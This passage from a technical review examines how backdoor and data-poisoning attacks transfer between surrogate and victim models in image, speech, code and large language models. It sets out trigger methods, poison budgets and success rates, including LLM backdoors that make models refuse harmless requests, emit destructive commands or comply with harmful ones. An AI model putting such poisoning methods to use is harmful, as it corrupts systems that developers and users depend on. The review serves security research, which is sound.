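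Zeng and colleagues argue that this pattern points towards the inside of the target class, and that its direction depends mainly on where the pictures of that class lie and much less on any one network's decision boundaries. Two accurate networks may have different boundaries, but both have to recognise birds, so a feature typical of birds should raise the "bird" score in both.

A simplified linear example shows how this helps the attacker. Suppose a dog picture scores 10 points higher for "dog" than for "bird", and the pattern's effect on that gap is proportional to its strength. If the pattern already adds 2 points towards "bird" in an unpoisoned victim, the poisons only need to raise that to about 3.4, because tripling the pattern's strength at test time then adds more than 10 points and puts "bird" ahead. An arbitrary pattern would start near 0. This makes transfer likely but doesn't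 guarantee it, because real networks are not linear and a surrogate may rely on features that other networks ignore.

The attacker in this study has only pictures of the target class and a public dataset that contains none of the victim's classes. For CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues trained the surrogate on TinyImageNet, fine-tuned it on birds for five passes and then optimized the trigger pattern for 1,000 steps. They altered 25 bird pictures (0.05% of the training set and 0.5% of the bird class) with ε = 16/255, and trained the victims from scratch with random crops and flips. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over three runs. EfficientNet-B0 is a compact convolutional network.

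| Victim | Surrogate: ResNet-18 | Surrogate: GoogLeNet | Surrogate: EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 97.4 | 99.5 | 82.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 99.6 | 100 | 100 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 99.97 | 100 | 87.8 |

Matching the surrogate's architecture to the victim's did not help. The average success rate was 95% for the three matching pairs and 97% for the six others. With the same number of poisons (25) and a matching ResNet-18 surrogate, Sleeper Agent succeeded only 6% of the time, even though it had to work on just one source class.

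Of the three surrogates, GoogLeNet worked best against every victim and also classified clean images most accurately. Zeng and colleagues conclude that an attacker should choose the most accurate surrogate rather than the one most similar to the victim. That fits their theory, but three surrogates are too few to establish it.

Six of the nine rates are above 99%, so any effect of a mismatch would be hard to see. A weaker trigger would make a better test. The attack still succeeded about 31% of the time on CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, so repeating all nine pairs at that bound could reveal differences between them.

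Much of the attack's strength comes from tripling the pattern at test time, which changes pixels by up to 48/255. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, kept the pattern to 16/255 in both training and testing. They used a small VGG-9 as the surrogate and 500 poisons, 20 times as many as in the original test. The attack's success rate was 60% on a VGG-16 and 50% on a ResNet-18. When they raised the limit to 32/255, it was 92% on both.

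The attack works fairly well even when the surrogate and victim are trained on different data. A surrogate trained only on TinyImageNet, without any images of the target class, still produced a trigger with an 86% success rate. On a set of celebrity faces, Zeng and colleagues achieved a 99.89% success rate by poisoning only three of 12,454 pictures, with ResNet-18 as both surrogate and victim.

However, a detector that looks for unusual fine-grained detail caught every triggered picture. Zeng and colleagues then restricted the trigger to smooth patterns, which lowered the detection rate to 59%. They poisoned 0.8% of the training set to reach a 90% success rate with the smooth trigger, 16 times as much as with the original trigger.

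### A bound for triggers that hide the class

Yu and colleagues' own attack takes the opposite approach to Narcissus, using a trigger that makes a bird harder to recognise. The attacker adds the same kind of perturbation to test pictures. They base the attack on a theorem about when a backdoor learned from correctly labelled pictures will carry over to pictures of other classes.

Let $G$ be a network trained on clean data and $F$ a network trained on the poisoned data. Write $G_t(x)$ and $F_t(x)$ for the probabilities they give to the target class $t$, and $P(x)$ for the trigger added to picture $x$, which may vary from picture to picture. The theorem has three conditions, with constants $a$, $b$ and $\lambda\ge1$:

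- The trigger hides the target class from the clean network, so that $\mathbb E[G_t(x+P(x))]\le a$ for pictures of that class.
- Triggers look similar across classes. For any set $A$ of triggers, $\Pr(P(x)\in A\mid y\neq t)\le\lambda\Pr(P(x)\in A\mid y=t)$.
- The change caused by poisoning responds to the trigger in the same way with or without a picture behind it: $\mathbb E\big|(F-G)_t(P(x))-(F-G)_t(x+P(x))\big|\le b$.

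If the original training pictures are independent draws from one source, then with high probability

$$\Pr\big[F\text{ does not label }x+P(x)\text{ as }t\big]\;\le\;\lambda\,O\!\left(\frac{R+\mathrm{Rad}}{\alpha}+r\right).$$

$R$ is the average loss of $F$ on the poisoned training set, and $\alpha$ is the poisoned share of the target class. $\mathrm{Rad}$ measures how easily networks of that size can fit random labels, and it usually shrinks as the training set grows. The remainder $r$ approaches 0 as $a$ and $b$ approach 0, $\lambda$ approaches 1, and the number of poisons grows.

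Intuitively, the bound holds because $F$ learns from the poisons to respond to the trigger, even when no bird is present. After training, $F$ labels a triggered bird "bird", but $G$ can't recognise that bird, so $F$ must have learned to do so from the poisons. Since triggers on dogs look like triggers on birds, $F$ should label a triggered dog "bird" too.

Because the bound divides by $\alpha$, it is much weaker for small budgets. An average training loss of 0.001 contributes 0.01 when 10% of the class is poisoned, but 0.2 when the share is 0.5%, as in the CIFAR-10 test of Narcissus. The $O$ also omits a constant, so the theorem shows which properties help a trigger but does not predict a success rate.

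The theorem explains little about transfer between architectures. $F$ and $G$ belong to the same family of networks, with the same fixed width and depth, and the surrogate does not appear in the bound. An attacker has no guarantee that a perturbation made on the surrogate also hides the class from $G$. Yu and colleagues rely here on the known tendency of evasion attacks to transfer, so they assume the part of transfer that is in question. The theorem also does not explain Narcissus, whose trigger raises the clean network's confidence and so violates the requirement to hide the class.

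The attack that follows from the theorem combines two kinds of noise. Most of the picture gets adversarial noise that prevents a VGG-9 from recognizing its class. The upper left corner gets noise from a two-layer network trained to make the corner an easy cue, which Yu and colleagues call a shortcut, for telling poisoned pictures from clean ones. They gave the attacker a random half of the CIFAR-10 training set, poisoned 1% of the whole set (10% of the target class) and kept ε at 16/255 in training and at test time.

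The same triggers succeeded 93% of the time on a ResNet-18, 91% on a VGG-16 and 90% on a wide 34-layer ResNet, all trained from scratch. None of these victims had the same architecture as either surrogate, so the results measure transfer to unknown architectures, although the VGG-9 surrogate is closely related to the VGG-16 victim. Yu and colleagues did not make triggers on the victims' own architectures, so the results do not show how much higher the success rates would have been with matching surrogates.

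They also tested the components separately, again poisoning 1% of the training set. The success rates in the table, given in percent, include test pictures that already belong to the target class, which most studies exclude. An attack with no effect would therefore score about 10%.

| Trigger | ε | Victim: ResNet-18 | Victim: VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial noise only | 16/255 | 22 | 44 |
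| Shortcut noise only | 16/255 | 30 | 33 |
| Both combined | 16/255 | 93 | 91 |
| One fixed pattern of random noise | 16/255 | 12 | 16 |
| One fixed pattern of random noise | 32/255 | 99 | 98 |

Adversarial noise made on a VGG-9 worked twice as often on a VGG-16 as on a ResNet-18. The VGG-16 may have been easier to attack in general, rather than more vulnerable because the noise came from another VGG. A trigger that needs no surrogate, which blacks out the same 200 randomly chosen pixels in every picture, also worked better on the VGG-16 (76% against 59%).

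The last row matters more for transfer between architectures, because random noise requires no surrogate and, at ε = 32/255, it worked almost every time on both networks. An attacker who can use a pattern that strong across the whole image has no transfer problem on a dataset like CIFAR-10. A surrogate allows a similar success rate with a trigger half as strong.

Changes to the victim's training weakened the combined attack far more than changes in architecture did. Stronger data augmentation reduced its success rate on a ResNet-18 from 93% to 40%. When the attacker used strong augmentation too, and a larger network for the shortcut noise, the rate recovered to 66%. A trigger made for CIFAR-10 did not work on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

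### One generator for every target class

*FFCBA* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) backdoors all the classes of a dataset at once. The attacker trains an autoencoder, here a network that takes a picture and a chosen class and produces noise to add to the picture. The attacker then adds "bird" noise to some birds, "dog" noise to some dogs and so on, poisoning 0.4% of the training set in total, which is also 0.4% of each class if the classes are equally large. At test time, the attacker can add any class's noise to any picture.

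Yin and colleagues compare two ways of training the noise generator. In the feature-spanning version, they disturb each picture by mixing in fine detail from another, and train the generator to produce noise that makes a surrogate recognise the original class again. The generator learns each class's noise only from pictures of that class. In the feature-migrating version, they first train the generator to produce noise that makes pictures of all other classes look like the target class, then adjust it briefly on pictures of the target class. On CIFAR-10, this first stage uses 45,000 pictures for each class instead of 5,000, and they attribute the feature-migrating version's better transfer to this increase.

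The feature-migrating version relies on the idea that noise strong enough to override the features in a dog image will also override those in a bird image, so a poisoned bird image still forces the network to learn the noise. Yin and colleagues derive this from a simplified kernel model of a neural network, assuming that images within a class are about equally similar to one another. They name handwritten digits and traffic signs as cases that fit this assumption but run their experiments on other datasets, where the argument is only a heuristic.

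The table shows average success rates in percent. ViT-B/16 is a standard vision transformer, and the ImageNet subset has 100 classes.

| Dataset and surrogate | Generator | ResNet-18 | VGG19 | DenseNet121 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Spanning | 99.75 | 99.88 | 94.38 | 96.96 | 74.14 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Migrating | 99.93 | 99.90 | 99.49 | 99.26 | 99.88 |
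| ImageNet subset, ResNet-18 | Spanning | 99.96 | 99.86 | 98.02 | 99.08 | 99.12 |
| ImageNet subset, ResNet-18 | Migrating | 99.38 | 99.34 | 99.46 | 99.04 | 99.22 |
| ImageNet subset, ViT-B/16 | Spanning | 74.10 | 99.46 | 62.08 | 70.48 | 99.52 |
| ImageNet subset, ViT-B/16 | Migrating | 99.30 | 99.60 | 99.26 | 99.10 | 99.84 |

The feature-spanning results show a clear loss from mismatched architectures. Yin and colleagues also tested every victim with a matching surrogate, and those rates were all above 99%, so no victim was hard to backdoor in itself. On CIFAR-10, the transformer's rate fell from 99.84% with a transformer surrogate to 74.14% with a ResNet-18 surrogate. On the ImageNet subset, DenseNet121's rate fell from 99.50% with a matching surrogate to 62.08% with a transformer surrogate.

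The dataset and the direction of transfer evidently matter as much as whether the networks are convolutional or transformers. On the ImageNet subset, noise made on a ResNet-18 worked almost perfectly on the transformer. Noise made on the transformer lost 25 to 37 points on three convolutional networks but almost nothing on a fourth, VGG19.

The feature-migrating version's success rate stayed above 99% everywhere, the best transfer to and from a transformer among the attacks described so far. Sleeper Agent poisons made on a ResNet-18 succeeded on a vision transformer only about a quarter of the time.

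Several conditions favoured the attacker. Unlike in Narcissus, the surrogate was trained on the victim's own training data. Yin and colleagues also used pretrained networks for at least two of the victims, and the transformer's 98% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images suggests that it was pretrained too. We therefore can't tell from these results how well the attack would work against a transformer trained from scratch.

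Some of the success also comes from the trigger itself, without any poisoning. When Yin and colleagues added feature-migrating noise made on a ResNet-18 to test pictures, unpoisoned networks misclassified them as the chosen class 29.72% of the time on VGG19 and 27.28% on DenseNet121. Poisoning accounts for the remaining 70 points or so. A trigger made of target-class features is partly an evasion attack, so a fair transfer test should also report its effect on unpoisoned networks.

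### Triggers made without a surrogate classifier

Zhu and colleagues, who had measured the label-consistent attack's 21-point drop from a VGG-16 to a ResNet-18, proposed a trigger designed without a classifier. The trigger is an attribute of the whole picture. A pretrained image editor gives the target person a purple high-top hairstyle in face images, and a style-transfer program makes photographs of objects look like oil paintings.

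Changing a person's hairstyle in a photograph alters many pixels by large amounts, but the result still looks like a photograph of the same person. The trigger can therefore be strong enough to compete with the person's true features without looking like noise. The attacker needs an image-editing program instead of a surrogate model, and has to edit the test pictures the same way.

Zhu and colleagues used a face dataset of 20 people with 400 training images each, and a 100-class subset of ImageNet with 500 training images per class. They altered 80% of the training images in the target class, which is 4% of the face training set and 0.8% of the ImageNet training subset.

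| Dataset | Victim: VGG-16 | Victim: ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, hairstyle trigger | 78.15% | 80.60% |
| ImageNet subset, painting-style trigger | 66.44% | 59.28% |

The success rate on the ResNet-18 was about 2 points higher for faces and 7 points lower for ImageNet. The attack uses no surrogate, so a mismatch between surrogate and victim cannot explain either difference. The choice of trigger and target had larger effects. On the ResNet-18, success rates ranged from 74% to 87% across four trigger hairstyles and from 78% to 89% across four target people.

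The attack's main weakness is that it has to alter a large share of the target class. With 60% of the class altered, the success rate was still above 50% on both datasets, but few attackers control that much of a class scraped from the web. Zeng and colleagues point out that people may supply their own photographs for face recognition, which makes that level of control more realistic there. The attribute also has to be rare in the training data. If other people in the dataset have purple high-tops, the network learns from their photographs that the hairstyle does not identify anyone.

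Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning*, exploit image resizing instead. Most image classifiers accept only certain input sizes, so the training software shrinks larger pictures. If it shrinks a picture from 448 × 448 to 112 × 112 pixels by keeping every fourth pixel in each direction, only one pixel in 16 reaches the network, and an attacker who changes just those pixels can hide a different picture among the rest. Real resizing functions may also blend neighbouring pixels, so Wang and colleagues use optimisation to find the necessary changes.

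In OmClic's face-recognition test, the full-size file shows person A and is labelled "A". After resizing, the network receives an image of person B with a blue square in the corner, still labelled "A". OmClic is therefore clean-label only to someone who looks at the original file. The network trains on dirty-label poisons, which explains why the attack does not depend on architecture. Its success rates are not directly comparable with those of attacks in which the network also receives correctly labelled images.

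Wang and colleagues poisoned 59 of 4,921 face pictures (1.2% of the training set) and reached a 100% success rate on a ResNet-18. With 30 poisons, the rate was 95.4%. The target person had 90 pictures, so even 30 poisons made up a third of that class. On a VGG-16, the original 59 poisons worked as well as an ordinary dirty-label attack. A test on DenseNet121 also succeeded, but it used a different dataset and therefore different poisons. All the victims were pretrained networks fine-tuned on the poisoned data.

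The attacker needs to know the model's input size instead of its architecture. Earlier camouflage attacks could prepare a picture for only one input size, but OmClic can cover up to five, and the backdoor tests used 96, 112 and 224 pixels per side. Each popular architecture has only a few common input sizes, so the size is easier to guess than the architecture, but the attack should fail if the victim uses a size the attacker didn't prepare for. As a lightweight defence, Wang and colleagues suggest resizing each picture to a random intermediate size before shrinking it to the final one. Checking the labels after resizing should also expose the poisons.

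### A surrogate that only chooses the pictures

A surrogate can also help choose which pictures to poison, without affecting the trigger. In *Wicked Oddities*, Nguyen, Ngoc-Hieu and colleagues (2024) add ordinary triggers to correctly labelled pictures that are unusual for their class. These pictures are already hard to recognise, so they need no perturbation from a surrogate. *Sleeper Agent* also selected pictures that were hard for its surrogate, but it needed a model trained on all the classes, while Nguyen and colleagues assume that the attacker has data from only the target class.

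Their main method uses a pretrained feature extractor $g$ and needs no training. For each picture $x$, it computes the average distance to the $k=50$ most similar pictures $x_i$ in the same class,

$$s(x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(1-\frac{g(x)^\top g(x_i)}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(x_i)\rVert}\right),$$

and the attacker poisons the pictures with the highest scores. On one CIFAR-10 class, these scores had a correlation of 0.50 with a standard measure of how hard each picture is to learn. The ranking is therefore only a rough substitute for one from a model trained on the victim's data.

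Even a rough ranking can be useful because mistakes do little harm. If the extractor misjudges an image, the attacker wastes part of the poisoning budget on an easy picture of a bird, but the trigger is unchanged and any network can still learn it. In a hidden-trigger attack, by contrast, a perturbation that has no effect on the victim can make the whole attack fail.

The next table gives success rates in percent on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the target class poisoned (1% of the training set). The extractor was a ResNet-50 pretrained on labeled ImageNet images.

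| Trigger | ResNet-18, random pictures | ResNet-18, chosen pictures | VGG19, random pictures | VGG19, chosen pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 45.01 | 92.14 | 78.39 | 89.61 |
| Blended image | 37.55 | 60.86 | 23.84 | 38.84 |
| Sine-wave stripes | 60.54 | 85.42 | 45.54 | 74.38 |

Choosing the pictures helped on both victims with every trigger. The patch gained 47 points on the ResNet-18 but only 11 on VGG19, where it already succeeded 78% of the time and had less room to improve. A ResNet extractor might still help most against another ResNet, although the stripes gained slightly more on VGG19 than on the ResNet-18. Without a VGG extractor for comparison, the results don't show how much a mismatch between extractor and victim reduces the gain.

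Nguyen and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 surrogate to distinguish the target class from a mixture of TinyImageNet pictures, and used its losses to find the hard examples. With the patch and the same budget, the attack success rate was 80.75% on a ResNet-18 victim and 81.01% on a VGG19 victim. The rates were almost identical even though only the ResNet-18 victim shared the surrogate's architecture.

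### How far the claims extend to transformers

Zeng and colleagues describe Narcissus as model-agnostic, and Yu and colleagues say their triggers transfer well between networks. Both teams tested only convolutional victim models, so their results do not show whether the triggers would work on a network as different as a vision transformer.

The benefit of selecting pictures with a convolutional network appears to transfer to vision transformers to some extent. Nguyen and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to choose the pictures, which raised the patch's success rate on a vision transformer from 11.26% to 47.20%. The same method raised the rate on DeiT, another vision transformer, only from 6.66% to 7.49% on traffic-sign data.

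The second result, on DeiT, probably reflects a poor match between the patch and the dataset more than anything specific to transformers, because the patch hardly worked on traffic signs with convolutional victims either. With 10% of the target class poisoned (0.38% of the training set), choosing which pictures to poison raised the patch's success rate from 5.80% to 8.47% on a ResNet-18 and from 6.38% to 8.46% on VGG19. The stripes did much better on the ResNet-18, where selection raised their success rate from 48.07% to 56.07%.

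Other work on backdoor triggers also gives mixed results on how much the victim's architecture matters. *LADDER* (2024) supports the view that it hardly matters. The IU attack of 2026 transferred well between convolutional networks but only partly to a transformer, where its success rate was 75.4% at a poison rate of 0.62%. A fair comparison between these attacks and the clean-label ones would need the same rule for labels and the same budget.

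## Surrogates and transfer in speech, code and language models, 2020 to 2026

In work on speech, code and text, "transfer" has four meanings, and an attack can succeed in one sense and fail in another:

- Poison transfer. The attacker computes the poisoned examples on a surrogate, and a different model trains on them. This is the meaning in most of the image research.
- Selection transfer. The attacker uses a surrogate only to choose which examples to poison. The trigger itself does not depend on the surrogate.
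- Teacher-to-student transfer. A model with a backdoor produces outputs that a second model learns to imitate, and the second model may pick up the backdoor.
- Trigger reuse. The attacker finishes a trigger on one model and applies it unchanged to another model, which has never trained on the poisoned data.

As with pictures, a mismatch between surrogate and victim should do less harm to a choice of examples than to a computed poison.

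In most of the studies of code and language models, the poisoned examples pair an input with a false output, as in dirty-label attacks on image models, so these attacks should transfer more easily than clean-label ones.

### Poisons computed on a surrogate

Gradients are harder to use on text than on images because words, unlike pixels, cannot be changed slightly. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020), Wallace, Zhao and colleagues used gradients to find wordings for poisoned examples that would push a model towards the attacker's goal after a training step. With 50 of these examples in its training set, a film-review classifier often rated text containing "James Bond" as positive regardless of its content, although none of the examples mentioned the name. The researchers also attacked a text generator and a translation system.

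Wallace and colleagues showed poison transfer only between models of one architecture. They computed the gradients on an ensemble of networks that had the victim's architecture but different random starts and amounts of training. They argued that an attacker can often guess the architecture, since transformers are standard for such tasks, and left other architectures to later work.

*Clean Label Attacks Against SLU Systems* (Li Xinyuan, Joshi and colleagues, 2024), a study of spoken language understanding (SLU), also assumes that the attacker knows the victim model's architecture, so it too is a same-architecture test. The attacker knows the training recipe as well, but not the random seed. The victim model takes short spoken household commands and outputs the action, object and place. The attack adapts Turner and colleagues' label-consistent backdoor. It alters recordings of "deactivate"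 commands to make them harder for a surrogate to recognise, and adds a short car horn. A victim trained on these recordings is meant to label "activate" commands as "deactivate" whenever the horn is present.

Correct labels made the attack much harder, as they do for images. With 1% of the eligible recordings poisoned, the success rate was 81.7% with wrong labels and 1.8% with correct ones. With 10% poisoned, the rates were 99.7% and 97.0%. Choosing recordings that were already difficult for the surrogate helped most when few recordings were poisoned, and raised the success rate from 21.0% to 79.5% with 5% poisoned. The study's abstract gives the poisoning percentages as shares of the training data, but in the experiments they are shares of the eligible recordings, which are only part of that data.

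At budgets below about 2.5%, success jumped between less than 25% and almost 100% from one budget to the next. Li Xinyuan and colleagues suspected that random variation in the victim's training caused the jumps. If so, two victims with the same design can differ as much as two with different designs, and a single run on each of two architectures would be nearly useless as a test of transfer.

### Flat regions and changes of dataset

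*Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that read a Python function and suggest a name for it or summarise it. Its attack, STAB, renames variables in the code so that a surrogate gives the attacker's chosen output, then pairs the altered code with that output. The new names differ from program to program. An older attack, AFRAIDOOR, does the same, but it uses a surrogate trained in the ordinary way and chooses the names one at a time.

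STAB instead trains its surrogate to settle in a flat region of the loss. Suppose ordinary training has reached a minimum at weights $\theta$, and that training on a different collection of code would have led to $\theta+\delta$. The slope at a minimum is zero, so for a small shift

$$L(\theta+\delta)\approx L(\theta)+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, which measures curvature. For a single weight and a shift of 0.1, a curvature of 100 raises the loss by 0.5, and a curvature of 1 raises it by only 0.005.

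A surrogate in a sharp minimum depends on details that a small shift would destroy, and a trigger designed on it may exploit those details. In a flat region, the surrogate works about equally well across a whole neighbourhood of weights, so the trigger is more likely to exploit patterns that other collections of code share. To find such a region, the attacker minimises the worst loss within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights:

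$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\;L(\theta+\delta).$$

This reasoning fits a change of dataset much better than a change of architecture. A victim with a different architecture has entirely different weights, so no small $\delta$ leads from the surrogate's weights to the victim's. It can only be hoped here that flat regions correspond to more general features. The sharpness-aware attack on images by He and colleagues was designed for similar reasons, and most of the gap between architectures remained.

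Chang and colleagues used three collections of Python code, which gives nine pairs of surrogate and victim data. They poisoned 5% of the fine-tuning data for two victim models, the pretrained transformers PLBART and CodeT5. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over both victims and both tasks.

| Attack | Surrogate and victim use the same collection | Different collections |
|---|---|---|
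| AFRAIDOOR | 85.2 | 77.5 |
| STAB | 85.9 | 85.0 |

AFRAIDOOR dropped nearly 8 points when the dataset changed, while STAB dropped about 1. The study's abstract reports a 12.4-point lead for STAB across datasets, but the individual results average to a lead of about 7.5. Gaps near 12 points appear only when the victim model is trained on Py150, the smallest of the three training sets.

Flat regions explain a good part of the improvement. When Chang and colleagues trained the surrogate normally and kept the rest of STAB, success on PLBART fell by 1.6 to 5.5 points, depending on the task and the victim's data. Searching for names one at a time, instead of choosing them jointly as STAB does, lowered success by 0.7 to 3.4 points.

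The effect of architecture is harder to isolate because the surrogate was always a small transformer with two encoder and two decoder layers, which matched neither victim. The attack evidently still works on larger pretrained transformers, and STAB's average success on the two victims differed by at most 1.1 points for the same task and data. But no experiment used a PLBART surrogate for PLBART or a CodeT5 surrogate for CodeT5, so it is unclear how much a closer match would have helped.

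### A fixed phrase and models of different sizes

An attacker could poison a code model without a surrogate by inserting the same useless snippet into every poisoned program. Such snippets transfer well but are easy to find. Chang and colleagues tested KillBadCode, a defence that looks for fragments whose removal makes code read more naturally. It found nearly every fixed snippet and reduced the attack's success rate to zero, while STAB still succeeded 73% of the time on average when the datasets differed.

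A fixed trigger works well if nobody removes it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. The poisoned documents contained a fixed phrase followed by gibberish. About 250 of them were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after the phrase, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack was unreliable.

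Those 250 documents made up only about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Expressing the poison budget as a percentage would therefore make large models seem much harder to attack, even though the attacker's work is nearly the same.

This is the closest language-model counterpart to the BadNets patch, since the attacker never uses a surrogate. However, all the models were transformers of one general design, so the experiment varied model size and amount of data rather than architecture.

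### Choosing reviews with another classifier

Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, tested whether poison samples selected with one model also work against another when their labels are correct. The attacker trains a surrogate on the victim's data and selects the target-class texts to which the surrogate gives the lowest probability of belonging to that class. Image attacks apply the same idea when the attacker chooses unusual pictures for a visible patch.

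Three of the four models were pretrained transformers: BERT, RoBERTa (similar in design, with more pretraining) and DistilBERT (a smaller model trained to imitate BERT). Kirci and Gursoy trained the fourth from scratch. It was an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text one word at a time. The next table shows success rates in percent on long film reviews, with a fixed sentence as the trigger and 2% of the training set poisoned.

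| Model that chose the reviews | Victim: LSTM | Victim: BERT | Victim: RoBERTa | Victim: DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 13 | 10 | 6 | 12 |
| LSTM | 16 | 44 | 5 | 55 |
| BERT | 16 | 62 | 90 | 74 |
| RoBERTa | 19 | 85 | 86 | 74 |
| DistilBERT | 21 | 72 | 91 | 78 |

Choices made with any of the transformers worked on all of them. Making them with the same model as the victim did not consistently help. On BERT, choices made with RoBERTa succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 62% for those made with BERT itself. Choices made with the LSTM were worse on every transformer, but on BERT and DistilBERT they were still far better than random ones.

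Attack success rates against the LSTM were low regardless of which model was used to select the reviews. Selecting them with the LSTM itself raised the rate only from 13% to 16%, so a mismatch between surrogate and victim explains little of the low success.

On a dataset of single sentences from reviews, attacks using examples chosen with the LSTM succeeded 81% of the time on BERT and 98% on DistilBERT, but never on RoBERTa. The RoBERTa result may have nothing to do with transfer. When Kirci and Gursoy chose examples at random, the attack also never succeeded on RoBERTa, and the model classified only half of the clean test sentences correctly, no better than guessing between two classes. Training evidently failed in that run, and it may have failed in the LSTM run too.

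The LSTM's architecture, its lack of the pretraining the others had, or its lower accuracy could explain its weaker choices. On the long reviews, it classified 86% of clean test texts correctly, against 92–93% for the transformers. Testing an LSTM with comparable pretraining, or a transformer trained from scratch, would help to separate these explanations.

### Pick Your Poison: which examples work on which language model

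Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *Pick Your Poison*, studied selection transfer in much larger models. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B, an open language model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, on ordinary requests and answers plus a handful of poisoned examples. They tested three behaviours, each set off by a fixed phrase (the first two share the same one):

- refusal, where the model declines harmless requests;
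- command, where it answers a harmless request with a destructive computer command;
- compliance, where it agrees to harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse.

Each poisoned example pairs a request with the attacker's reply, so this is not a clean-label attack. Changing only the requests used for poisoning, while keeping the trigger, the reply and the number of poisons fixed, moved the success rate from 3% to 80%.

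The method, called SAILS, trains a small text model on the results of several hundred complete fine-tuning runs to predict how well a group of poisons will work. The model then ranks many more groups than anyone could test. In the smaller of two set-ups, with two to five poisons among 100 or 200 clean examples, the chosen groups succeeded 72% of the time for refusal, 92% for command and 67% for compliance. Random groups averaged 4%, 39% and 28%.

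To test transfer, Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned nine other models on ten groups chosen using LLaMA-3-8B and ten random groups. Five were other Llama models, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. The rest were Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-4B and Yi-1.5-9B, from four other developers. They measured the loss on the attacker's reply when the trigger was present. A lower loss means a stronger backdoor. For example, a loss of 0.26 corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-0.26}\approx0.77$ for each token (word or word fragment) of the reply.

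For each model, the table compares the best of the ten chosen groups with the best of the ten random ones.

| Behaviour | Chosen group better, other Llama models | Chosen group better, other families | Largest advantage | Largest disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 3 of 5 | 3 of 4 | 0.16 (LLaMA-3.1-8B) | 0.04 (LLaMA-3.2-1B) |
| Command | 3 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 0.76 (LLaMA-3.2-3B) | 0.43 (Mistral-7B) |
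| Compliance | 3 of 5 | 3 of 4 | 0.20 (Mistral-7B) | 0.16 (LLaMA-3.2-3B) |

For refusal and compliance, many of the chosen groups also beat the random average when Muhamed and colleagues averaged the loss over all nine models. Results for command were mixed. On Mistral-7B, the best chosen group reached a loss of 0.438, while the best random group reached 0.006, at which the model is almost certain to output the command.

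The counts are weaker evidence than they look. If choosing on LLaMA-3-8B made no difference elsewhere, the chosen group should win about half of the comparisons. It won 16 of 27, and chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in five. Many margins were also tiny. On Gemma-2-9B, for example, the chosen group won the refusal comparison with a loss of 0.590 against 0.591.

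A lower loss also does not necessarily mean that the backdoor works. On LLaMA-3-8B, a sample of random refusal groups had an average loss of 0.86, and 82% of random groups never produced the refusal. On five of the nine other models, even the best chosen refusal group had a loss above 1, so the attack may have failed completely on those models. If it did, it hardly matters which group had the slightly lower loss. Muhamed and colleagues give only losses for the nine models, not the success rates needed to check this.

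Model family seemed to matter only for the Command behaviour. Averaged over all groups, the chosen groups had an advantage of 0.09 on the other Llama models and a disadvantage of 0.03 outside the family. In the comparison of best groups, however, the Llama advantage comes entirely from LLaMA-3.2-3B. Without that model, the chosen groups would be slightly worse on average within the family too.

Muhamed and colleagues chose the examples for Qwen3-4B and Kimi-K2.5, a model with a trillion parameters, by repeatedly fine-tuning the victim model itself, so the study's strong results on these models do not show transfer. The 72% success rate on Kimi-K2.5 shows that an attacker can choose effective examples without seeing the weights, provided they can pay for fine-tuning and test the result.

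Changing how a model is trained could affect an attack's success as much as changing the model. Muhamed and colleagues doubled the clean training data for LLaMA-3-8B but kept the poisons they had already chosen. The attack's success rate fell to 0% when every training step used the whole dataset, but reached 71% in some runs with ordinary small-batch training.

### Why the victim's own scores were a poor guide

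A cheaper way to choose examples is data attribution, which estimates from gradients how much each training example would contribute to a given behaviour. One such method, TRAK, gives example $i$ the score

$$s_i=\bar g^\top F^{-1} g_i,$$

where $g_i$ is the example's training gradient, $\bar g$ is the average gradient on triggered prompts, and $F$ corrects for directions in which clean training already varies a lot. This is a refined relative of gradient alignment. An attacker with access to the victim would naturally calculate the scores there.

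Muhamed and colleagues calculated the scores on each of ten models and tested each model's resulting selection on all ten. For every victim model and every behaviour, some other model's scores led to a better selection than the victim's own. They conclude that the scores are specific to one model and do not transfer. But model-specific scores should work best on the model they came from, and these did not, so it seems more likely that they are a poor guide to selection for any model.

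Other results in the study support this reading. On LLaMA-3-8B, Muhamed and colleagues measured the effect of each example on its own and compared these effects with TRAK's ranking. The correlation was 0.52 for refusal and 0.23 for command. For compliance it was −0.17, so the highest-scoring examples tended to be among the least effective.

Even perfect scores for single examples would miss how examples work together. The effect of a group $S$ is roughly

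$$R(S)=c+\sum_{i\in S}a_i+\sum_{\substack{i<j\\ i,j\in S}}b_{ij}+\cdots,$$

and adding up individual scores keeps only the $a_i$. For refusal, a group built up one example at a time had a success rate of 0% with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four. Four copies of the best single example scored 0%.

"Never" should also be read with caution because the victim's own scores were compared with those of nine other models. If all ten sources were equally good, the victim's would come first in only a tenth of cases, and would miss first place in all 30 about 4% of the time. The result is good evidence that using the victim gives no large advantage, but weaker evidence that the victim is an especially bad source.

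### From a teacher to a student

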